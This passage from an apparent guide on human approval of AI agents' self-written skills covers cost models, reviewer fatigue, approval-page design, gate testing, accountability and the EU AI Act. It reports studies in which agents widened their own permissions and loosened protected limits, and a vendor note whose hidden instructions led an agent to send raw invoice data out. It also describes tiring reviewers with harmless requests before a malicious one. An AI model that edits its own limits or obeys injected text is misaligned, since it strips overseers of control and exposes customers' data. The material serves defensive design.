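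The decision can also change if the harm can be undone. Suppose the company backs up its system before each deployment and can restore it quickly, so that a bad script does $5,000 of harm instead of $50,000. At the same catch rate, the gain from approval falls to $100, less than the $163 cost, so the agent should use the script immediately. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which sets out criteria for how far to automate an action, ranks reversibility first because it "converts an error into a cost".

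The average cost per script under each arrangement shows how much the backup is worth:

| | Use at once | Wait for approval |
|---|---|---|
| Without the backup | $2,500 | $1,663 |
| With the backup | $250 | $313 |

If the backup costs less than about $1,400 per script, the company is better off paying for it and skipping approval than requiring approval without a backup. A company that considers only approval could miss the cheaper protection.

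### When drafts queue for one reviewer

The wait, which the calculation so far treats as fixed, depends on how many other drafts the reviewer has. In a larger company, one person might review the drafts from all the agents and be able to decide 12 an hour. If drafts arrive at random at an average of λ an hour, and review times also vary at random, the mean time from arrival to decision is 1/(12 − λ) hours. *SARC* (2026), a framework for building limits into agents, uses the general form of this calculation for any number of reviewers.

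| Drafts arriving per hour | Mean time to a decision | Drafts waiting or under review | Total delay that one more draft causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 minutes | 1 | 20 minutes |
| 10 | 30 minutes | 5 | 3 hours |
| 11 | 1 hour | 11 | 12 hours |
| 11.8 | 5 hours | 59 | 300 hours |

Raising the rate from 10 drafts an hour to 11.8 adds 18 per cent to the work but makes the wait ten times as long. At 12 or more, the queue grows without limit. Real waits would probably be longer, because agents tend to produce drafts in bursts and reviewers don't work around the clock.

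Suppose the $40 lost while the deployment script waits comes from a half-hour delay. At 11.8 arrivals an hour, the wait is five hours and the loss is $400. This raises the total cost of approval from $163 to $505, still below the $1,000 gain. But if a reviewer with 59 drafts on the list starts to skim and the catch rate drops from 0.4 to 0.2, the gain falls to $500, slightly less than the cost of approval.

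The last column gives the waiting time that one more draft adds, summed over all drafts including itself. At 10 arrivals an hour, a checklist waits half an hour and adds two and a half hours to the other drafts' combined wait. If each hour of waiting costs $8, including the other drafts' delay raises the cost of approving the checklist from $10.60 to about $30. *Queue & AI* (2026) calls this the congestion cost of a reviewer's time. It also applies to the time spent on each draft, since reading one more carefully makes the rest wait longer. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) likewise separates the fixed labour cost of a review from a delay cost that grows with the queue.

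A company that can't review everything should therefore choose which drafts to review by expected saving. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves that someone with time for *k* reviews should spend them on the *k* cases where review saves most, and stop early if the saving reaches zero. The proof assumes good estimates of the savings. Here, reviewing the script saves $837 and reviewing the checklist loses $9, so the checklist should go unreviewed even when the reviewer is idle. If some drafts take much longer to read than others, it makes sense to rank them by saving per minute.

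The company also needs to limit how many drafts reviewers receive each day. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes plotting reviewers' daily workload against their errors and setting the cap below the point where errors start to rise. When drafts exceed the cap, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests slowing the agents down, pausing the less important ones or adding reviewers. The company should not let a draft go live just because nobody reviewed it in time. SARC treats an unanswered request as refused, since approving by default would remove the check when reviewers are busiest.

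At the software company that He and colleagues studied, the number of people reviewing code grew much more slowly than the number of pull requests. Pull requests with the AI label took about 20 per cent longer than others to go from first human review to completion, after controlling for author, month and size. The company kept up mainly by having work bypass human review.

### Attention as a limited budget

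*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates what happens when each request also makes the reviewer worse at judging the next one. Turan collected 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, most of them hard to judge, and labelled 83 of the 125 dangerous enough to need approval or a block. Fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score, and actions above a chosen score went to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer judged perfectly up to a set capacity, after which reliability fell by two percentage points with each further request, to a minimum of 20 per cent.

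| Reviews before fatigue sets in | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every case, sending everything to the reviewer was less safe than sending about two-thirds. Turan says this follows from the fatigue he assumed and isn't a finding about people. In Yan's experiment, 18 prompts seem to have been too few to tire anyone, so this result isn't a reason for a company with a few drafts a week to withhold any of them from the reviewer. Even at the best setting, a high share of dangerous actions got through, partly because the cases were hard and the model scored them poorly.

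The rule above treats the catch rate as a fixed number, but if fatigue works even roughly as Turan assumes in the simulation, the catch rate for the deployment script depends on how many checklists the reviewer read first. The company then can't decide about each draft separately.

An attacker could exploit the same weakness. In another simulation, Turan placed one malicious action after a series of harmless ones, with a reviewer whose capacity was 25. After 50 harmless actions, a cautious policy that sent 88 per cent of them to the reviewer let the malicious one through 40 per cent of the time. A policy that sent 26 per cent stopped the malicious action every time until there were about 100 harmless ones, but by 250 it did no better than the cautious policy. Someone who can send text to an agent, for instance by email, might similarly prompt it to write dozens of harmless skills before a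 harmful one.

A little evidence from outside simulations suggests that concentrating attention helps. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites 2025 research in which sending selected cases for closer checking detected about 15 per cent more problems than checking everything, at the same low rate of false alarms. But the book acknowledges that its own claim that this saves human attention is a design argument unsupported by measurements.

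### Where the calculation breaks down

Nobody can look up the chance that a new kind of skill is bad, and people may not agree on which skills are bad. Turan had a language model play three different reviewers and label his 125 actions. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of them safe, while the cautious one called 45 safe. Real reviewers might agree more than these did, or less.

The company can partly avoid this problem by calculating how common bad instructions must be before waiting is worthwhile. With the other inputs unchanged, the threshold is about 1 in 118 for the deployment script and four in five for the checklist. Almost everyone would know whether their own estimates were above or below those thresholds. With the backup in place, though, the script's threshold rises to about 8 per cent, and a person who can only say "somewhere between 2 and 20 per cent" cannot tell whether to wait.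 In that case it is reasonable to hold the first few scripts for approval and record how many are bad.

An agent with no recorded errors may still have a substantial error rate. The paper on financial documents gives the highest error rate that is still plausible after *n* faultless cases, at 95 per cent confidence, as 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). After 40 good scripts in a row, the true rate could still be as high as 7.2 per cent. The company would need about 354 in a row to be confident that fewer than 1 in 118 is bad. Both figures assume independent cases, but an agent that copies most of each script from the last one is closer to repeating a single case.

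The rule also ignores who bears the harm and who gets the benefit. Suppose the inbox checklist tells the agent to forward invoices to an outside address, and a mistake there exposes a customer's bank details. The company might count $20 of harm for the time it takes to apologise, while the customer loses $2,000. If the company counts the customer's loss, the gain from approval rises from $1.60 to about $162, so it should wait. Even with the right figure, the customer hasn't agreed to the risk, and someone else benefits from the time saved by not waiting. When the harm would fall on people who get none of the benefit, the company should hold the instruction for approval unless it can and will compensate them in full.

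Irreversible losses are a problem because *H* is an average. A figure of $50,000 could mean that nearly every bad script costs about that much, or that one in a hundred costs $5 million and the rest cost nothing. The rule gives the same answer for both, but the second could close the company. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) describes a better test, which lets an agent act on a stored memory only if both the expected loss is low enough and the chance of a serious loss is below a fixed limit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) goes further and sends every irreversible action to a person, however confident the agent is. The stricter rule suits losses that money can't repair, such as a patient's privacy or the only copy of someone's research.

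Averages are also misleading when many agents share an error. If 50 agents each write their own deployment script, and each script independently has a 5 per cent chance of being bad, two or three will usually fail. If one agent writes the script and the other 49 copy it, there is a 5 per cent chance that all 50 fail. The average number of failures is 2.5 either way, but the company can recover from three broken servers much more easily than from 50, particularly if all 50 write bad data into the same backup.

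Errors can also spread from one instruction to the next. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models an agent whose unreviewed mistakes make later ones more harmful. In the book's example, an unreviewed action does a third as much harm as a review costs, so without this effect no action would be worth reviewing. With it, the cheapest policy is to review about a fifth of the actions. A company may therefore have good reason to review some skills that fail the test above, starting with those the agent builds on most.

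### Changes to the agent's own permissions

A change to the agent's permissions may do no harm by itself and still make every later calculation wrong. Suppose the agent asks for permission to skip the backup before a deployment, because backups are slow. Skipping a backup destroys nothing, so its *H* looks close to zero, and under the rule the agent would use the change at once. But the company has been letting deployment scripts go live without approval because of that backup. Without it, the average cost of each script rises from $250 to $2,500. If the agent writes 20 more scripts before anyone notices, the change costs the company $45,000 on average.

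*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) makes the general point that an agent that modifies itself may no longer match what a person approved. The company would have to redo every earlier decision, and probably wouldn't know it needed to.

A fixed rule avoids this by holding all such changes without estimating their costs and benefits. SARC gives one argument for fixed limits. Suppose an action usually earns $1,000 but occasionally breaks a limit, which costs $1 million. On average, the action is worth taking if the chance of a violation is below about 1 in 1,000. Raising the penalty lowers that threshold, but for any finite penalty the action still looks worthwhile if the chance is small enough. Taking the action is then reasonable if the estimate of that chance is sound, but with permissions, much of the evidence for the estimate comes from the agent's own work.

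Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, build their design around this weakness. When a user grants an agent authority, software outside the agent's control fixes a ceiling on what the agent can affect. An agent with a good record may get more freedom below the ceiling, but only a new grant from the user can raise the ceiling itself, which is "a bound that no performance can move". The grant also lists the kinds of change that leave it valid, so an ordinary memory note needn't cancel it, while a new tool might. Zhang and Zhang prove that the ceiling holds if the software monitors every protected action, but they haven't tested the design on working agents.

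Hossain and Mahmud (2026), in *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits*, tested a fixed rule. Their work began with a user who asked an agent running on software called Dispach to create a file in a folder it wasn't allowed to write to. The agent added the folder to its own list of permitted locations and created the file. In the experiment, a model with permission to change its settings, but no rule about which ones, loosened a protected limit on 25 of 72 requests. The user had named the change in 17 of those cases, and in the other eight had asked only for a result, such as reaching the agent from a laptop on the same wifi.

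Telling the model not to do this only partly worked. A prompt that listed the forbidden settings by name stopped every request that used those names, but made no difference when the user described a goal. A prompt that described the forbidden effects had the opposite result. With a check in the software that saves the settings, agents across two models tried to save a forbidden change in 65 of 167 cases and never succeeded. The experiment used only six wordings for each type of request, so the rate of attempts in ordinary work could be quite different.

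Some working systems already have such a rule. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) lets its coding agents for scientists edit files freely in the user's project and data folders. The agents must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home folder, because a file there could change their permissions. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, says clear rules have the advantage that people can predict what they require and see when someone breaks them. A reviewer can check whether a file could change permissions much faster than they can estimate whether a skill's expected harm exceeds $8,000.

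### Getting round a fixed rule

The main objection to fixed rules is that agents and people find ways around them. Hossain and Mahmud's check covers one tool. If the agent can also run shell commands, it can edit the settings file directly, and turning on the shell counts as a permitted change. Turan's approval system has a similar gap because it works only if the agent chooses to ask for approval. He suggests making this system the agent's only route to its tools or, better, running the agent without direct access to files and networks.

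A strict approval rule gives people a reason to get around it, and they have easy ways to do so. According to Anthropic, approval fatigue at Gusto was pushing engineers towards bypassing permission checks entirely. Someone who skips the checks to avoid 50 pointless prompts also loses the one that protects the database. Fixed rules can also be wrong for cases nobody foresaw, so Anthropic uses them only for a few especially high-stakes kinds of behaviour in its models.

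These are good reasons to keep the list of fixed rules short, but not to let an agent change its own permissions. Such changes should be rare, so holding them for approval adds little to anyone's queue, and software can recognise most of them without judging what the text means. People also need a legitimate way to make these changes, or they will find ways around the rule. In Dispach, the agent can't tell its owner from a stranger who has sent it a message, so the owner can't loosen a limit by asking and has to edit the settings file by hand. In Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier never approves actions on a certain list, so a person who wants one of them has to run the command personally or leave the mode. Both methods take a few seconds and require a person to act outside the conversation with the agent.

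## Running an approval step and answering for it

A company that decides to hold an instruction for approval has to build the approval step. The reviewer needs to see the right text, and the software has to make sure that only this text goes live. If a fault gets through anyway, someone has to answer for it, and it is easier to decide who beforehand.

### The procedure, in order

1. **Keep the draft inactive.** The agent saves it where the harness doesn't load instructions, so a forgotten draft does nothing.
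2. **Show what the reviewer needs.** This means the exact change, the agent's reason for it, the job and documents it came from, and what will probably happen when the agent follows it.
3. **Bind the approval to that version.** The software takes a fingerprint of the draft and checks it again before making the draft live. If anything has changed, the approval doesn't count.
4. **Let requests expire without taking effect.** If nobody answers, nothing changes.
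5. **Keep the agent from approving its own draft.** The account that runs the agent has no permission to make a draft live.
6. **Record the decision.** The record includes refusals, and the agent can't edit it.
7. **Review again when the model or tools change.**

The fingerprint has to cover every file the instruction uses. Step 3 of the longer deploy-staging skill runs `scripts/migrate.sh`, so if the fingerprint covers only SKILL.md, the agent can rewrite the script after someone approves the skill. A draft should also lapse if the live skill changes in the meantime, as OpenClaw's proposals did. In July 2026, OpenClaw also reran its security scanner before applying a draft and saved rollback data before changing any live file.

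In the same version of OpenClaw, a draft stayed pending if the approval prompt timed out, and a person could decide later. OpenClaw also told agents not to keep retrying an expired request, which is sensible because a person who is asked the same question repeatedly may approve it just to stop the prompts. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's media and technology regulator, recommends denying an action by default when the approval system fails or nobody is available to decide.

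An instruction alone isn't enough to keep the agent from approving its own draft. If the agent accepts approval in conversation, it has to interpret the user's words and might take "fine, carry on" as consent to a skill the user has forgotten about. A button on a separate page is clearer, but an agent that controls the user's browser could press it, so the page should require a login the agent doesn't have. The agent also shouldn't choose which drafts need approval. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, leaves that choice to the people who design or operate the system. It also recommends denying agents write access to logs.

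The record should name the reviewer and include the approved version, what the approval page showed, the time and the reason for the decision. AAIF, an industry foundation for agent software, recommends also recording the active model and policy version. Without these details, nobody can tell later whether the agent misread a sound skill or followed a bad one. For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests that reviewers write a justification before they approve or refuse. This takes a minute and makes it harder to decide without reading the request, though a hurried reviewer can paste the same sentence every time.

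A new model may follow an approved skill differently, but reviewers who had to reapprove 30 skills after every model update would soon skim them. A company can instead rerun its test tasks after an update and ask a person to review only the skills that failed or that can take irreversible actions. When the agent gets a new tool, any skill that might use it needs a closer look, because a previously harmless instruction to "tell the customer" has more serious consequences once the agent can send email.

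### What to show the reviewer

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a request in which every visible detail is acceptable. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note cause the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. To see the problem, a reviewer has to trace the file back to the invoice rows and check it against the user's original restriction.

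The researchers designed an approval page around that connection. It quotes the user's original restriction and shows the actual tool, file and recipient, taken from the software's own records because the agent's account may be wrong. A single statement then describes the combined effect of the earlier steps and the pending action. In this case, the attachment contains material built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The reviewer can open the recorded events behind the statement, and the page marks any missing evidence. The page leaves it to the reviewer to judge whether the action breaks the restriction.

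Hossain and colleagues tested this page on 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media, assigning 20 to each of four versions. Each participant decided on 12 requests, six of which broke the user's restrictions.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
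| The exact details of the tool call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The restriction and a full log in time order as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Unsafe approvals were 22.5 percentage points lower with the full log than with the short description. Organizing the same facts around the consequence was associated with a further fall of about 8 points, but the 95 per cent interval runs from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8, so the reorganization may not have helped. A small company that can't build software to trace where each file came from could therefore get much of the benefit by showing people the original restriction and the log.

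The better-informed reviewers took about twice as long and refused slightly more legitimate requests. The extra seconds matter little to someone who reviews two skills a week, but they add up for a developer who answers 50 prompts a day. The consequence statement did not help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps. People approved seven of 30 of these unsafe requests with the statement and the same number with the log. Reviewers in ordinary work would probably do worse with every version, because they rarely see a bad request, whereas half of the requests in the study were bad.

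IMDA advises companies to keep approval requests short, without long logs or raw data, and to make the risk clear. The experiment supports this only in part, since people did worst with the shortest request and did better with a long log. A short statement with the log one click away would fit both IMDA's advice and the experiment's results.

For a skill, the statement is harder to write. The volunteers judged single actions whose history was complete, so software could work out the effect from its records. The effects of deploy-staging depend on future deployments, and somebody has to predict them. The software can supply the changed lines, the source and the version, but the agent or another model will usually write the prediction, and the page should label it as one. A request for step 4 might look like this:

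```
Change       Adds to deploy-staging:
             "4. If the migration fails, reset the staging
             database and run the migration again."
Reason       The migration failed on Thursday and worked
             after a reset.
Source       Thursday's deployment log. The agent read no
             web pages or outside email during the job.
Prediction   After any failed migration, the agent will
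             delete everything then in the database.
Backup       The skill makes no copy first.
Not known    Why the migration failed.
             Who else uses the staging database.
Version      7f3a91
Expires      Next Thursday, 17:00
```

The two unknowns are probably the most useful lines. A reviewer who asks why the migration failed and who else uses the database could find the lock on the customer table and learn about the sales team, even though that team hadn't entered any data that Thursday. An agent may not notice what it doesn't know, so the company should put both questions on the form for every skill that deletes data.

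### Testing the gate and its reviewers

An approval step can fail without producing an error, and drafts then go live without approval. OpenClaw versions before 2026.5.6 had a flaw that could let the software apply a skill even when its settings required approval, according to OSV's public vulnerability record *CVE-2026-53808* (2026).

A company can test its approval step with a harmless draft, such as a skill that adds a line to an empty file. The tester asks the agent to activate the draft without approval, then approves the draft and changes one word in it. The tester also edits a script the draft uses, lets an approval request expire and disconnects the approval service. The draft should stay inactive every time. These tests take perhaps half an hour, and the company should repeat them after every update to the agent. ASD's ACSC recommends regular checks of whether agents can get around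 their safeguards, including human approval.

Software that works out consequences needs its own test, because the reviewer never sees a consequence it misses. In the experiment with volunteers, Hossain and colleagues assumed that the statements on the page were correct. In a separate test without people, their monitor detected 107 of 120 violations and raised false alarms on five of 120 harmless requests. When it blocked the actions it flagged or couldn't assess, successful attacks fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 with one agent and from 58 to 7 with another. Each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 harmless jobs.

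Those results depended on complete records of the agent's actions. When some records were missing, the monitor detected 64 per cent of violations spread over several steps, down from 86 per cent. With those records missing, blocking every uncertain case let the agent finish only 77 per cent of its harmless jobs. A company that connects a new tool without logging the tool's effects could weaken the gate in this way, even if it never changes the gate's settings.

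The company should also test its reviewers with seeded faults, which are deliberate mistakes placed in drafts to see whether anyone objects. The software marks these drafts so that they can never go live, even if a reviewer approves them. The company should tell reviewers in advance that some drafts are tests, without saying which, and show them the faults afterwards. Seeded drafts should arrive at the normal pace and look like the agent's other work. If one draft in five contains a seeded fault, reviewers will be more alert than usual, and the test will overstate how well they normally perform.

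Suppose the company plants 20 such faults over several months and the reviewers catch three. The measured catch rate is 3/20, or 15 per cent, but with so few cases the true rate could be quite different. The simple margin used earlier for pass rates gives 15 per cent plus or minus 15.6, which includes impossible values below zero. The Wilson interval works better for small samples:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

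With *p* = 0.15, *n* = 20 and *z* = 1.96, it runs from about 5 to 36 per cent.

That range is wide, but it can still inform a decision. The deployment script example used a catch rate of 40 per cent, which now looks too high. At 15 per cent, approval would prevent $375 of harm on average, more than its $163 cost, but at 5 per cent it would prevent only $125. The company should probably keep the approval step while it improves the request page or gives reviewers more time.

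Reducing the margin at this rate to 5 percentage points either way would take about 200 seeded faults, or nearly four years at one a week. A small test also can't reliably show whether a new page helped. If reviewers caught three of 20 faults before the change and eight of 20 after it, a difference at least that large in either direction would arise by chance about one time in six even if the page had no effect.

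The kind of fault the company plants also matters, so it should count visible ones, like the database reset, separately from hidden ones, like the lock. It should also count refusals of sound drafts. It shouldn't punish people for missing a planted fault, because the safest way for them to avoid punishment would be to refuse every draft.

IMDA suggests measuring how often reviewers reject or modify an agent's proposals and how long they take. A company already has this data from ordinary decisions and can use it to decide when to plant some faults for reviewers to catch. A very low rejection rate or very short review times would be a reason to do so, though neither proves that reviewers are careless.

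### When the reviewer couldn't have found the fault

Suppose a reviewer approves deploy-staging after changing step 4 to "stop and ask". The next migration fails because of the lock, which the file never mentioned, and the team misses a customer demonstration. If the company holds the reviewer responsible, it treats the approval as a guarantee that the reviewer couldn't have given. Reviewers who expect this will either refuse nearly all drafts, because they can't fully check them, or approve them and hope nothing goes wrong.

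It seems fairer to hold reviewers responsible for what a competent person could have found with the same information, time and authority. The reviewer would answer for leaving the reset in, because anyone can read that line. Whoever designed the approval page would answer for leaving out the log of the failed migration, and whoever owns the staging server would answer for letting the agent delete a database that had no backup. If a manager sent the reviewer 60 drafts that morning, the manager is partly responsible.

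A case study in IMDA's framework shows that PwC Singapore, a professional services firm, divides responsibility in a similar way for agents that draft reports. The owner of the use case is accountable for using the system responsibly and making sure that people oversee it. The development team is responsible for the system's safeguards and manages model updates. Staff must check a draft before they use it, but they don't have to vouch for the model.

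If an agent causes harm, everyone involved may blame someone else. A company can prevent this by naming one person in advance for each agent. That person first helps whoever was harmed, then works out which part of the process failed. The sales team should not have to find out who approved step 4 before anyone restores their data. The company owes them that help even if no one was careless.

"Nobody could have found it" could also become an excuse. Seeded faults provide some evidence of whether it is true. If most reviewers miss a certain kind of fault even with enough time and the right information, the process is to blame when one gets through. If reviewers find 18 of 20 seeded faults when they have ten minutes but only 3 of 20 on an ordinary morning, someone could have found the fault, and the company should ask who decided how much time reviewers got.

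### When nobody saw the change

Immediate use removes the reviewer, but someone still decided that changes of this kind could take effect without review. That person answers for the decision, much as a manager answers for letting staff spend up to $50 without asking. The manager doesn't check each purchase but chooses the limit, and has to lower it if the receipts look wrong. Whoever lets an agent use its own instructions immediately chooses which files and accounts it can reach, whether anyone is notified of each change, and how long old versions are kept.

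This only works if someone made the choice. A person who installed OpenClaw after August 2026 and never opened its settings got immediate use by default. The developers chose that default and share some responsibility for its foreseeable effects, particularly if users in some channels get no notice of a changed skill. But the developers didn't give the agent access to the company's database. A company can make clear who is responsible on its side by recording who owns each agent and having that person confirm the approval setting, even if they leave it unchanged.

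If a model checks the changes, the owner also has to know how well it checks. A second model could check the first, but then someone has to check the second, and both may miss the same problems. Eventually a person has to compare a model's decisions with answers that don't come from a model. EVOLVE's developers did this by having security researchers check its auditor's work.

A small company can do something similar by keeping a set of faulty and sound drafts and running them through the checking model whenever the model or its instructions change. Models don't tire, so it can use hundreds of drafts at little cost. The owner should also read a random sample of the real changes the model approved, because the test drafts contain only faults that someone thought of. If the owner reads 20 and finds nothing wrong, up to about 14 per cent of the approved changes could still be bad, at 95 per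 cent confidence.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14, on human oversight, applies only to high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that agents aren't a separate category in the Act and have to meet the high-risk requirements only if they count as high-risk. High-risk systems include AI in regulated products covered by Annex I and AI for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment. According to a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines make a system's intended purpose decisive for the Annex III group. A coding agent that deploys a web application to a staging server is therefore probably outside Article 14, while an agent intended to rank job applicants is probably covered.

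The European Commission's *Article 14* legally requires the provider, usually the company that develops the AI system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build them into the system or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely.

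They must also be able to stay aware of "automation bias", which the text describes as a possible tendency to rely automatically or too much on the system's output. The article doesn't set a catch rate or limit how many decisions one person may review. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law focuses on providers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can warn people about over-reliance, but the deployer decides how many drafts each person has to review. Awareness may not be enough, since the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues who knew of incidents were no more careful than the rest.

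Article 14 does not require a person to approve each change that an agent makes to its instructions. Its closest requirement is for remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before the deployer acts on it. Some law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum uses are exempt. The rule applies to the system's output, not to changes to the system.

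A provider could still decide that approval is the right measure for a particular system. If a recruitment agent wrote itself a skill that ranked applicants with career gaps lower, and the skill took effect without notice, the people overseeing the agent could hardly claim to understand how it worked. Telling them about the change and letting them reverse it might satisfy the article. But applicants could miss out on a job because of the skill before anyone noticed, so approval seems the safer way to comply.

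These duties don't apply yet. The EU postponed them in 2026, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists start dates of 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I.

The 2026 guidance on agents is more specific than the law about when to ask a person for approval, but companies don't have to follow it. ASD's ACSC recommends human approval where an error would have serious consequences, such as resetting systems or deleting critical records. It also advises companies to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which is stricter than most will want. IMDA lists permanent deletion, payments and sent messages among the actions that may need approval. Following either would mean asking a person to approve Friday's database reset, regardless of the skill's instructions.

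IMDA recommends that companies define in advance what triggers a review of changes to an agent and sort those changes into categories, because a small change to one agent can affect others that depend on it. It accepts that continuous human oversight of all agent workflows becomes impractical at scale.
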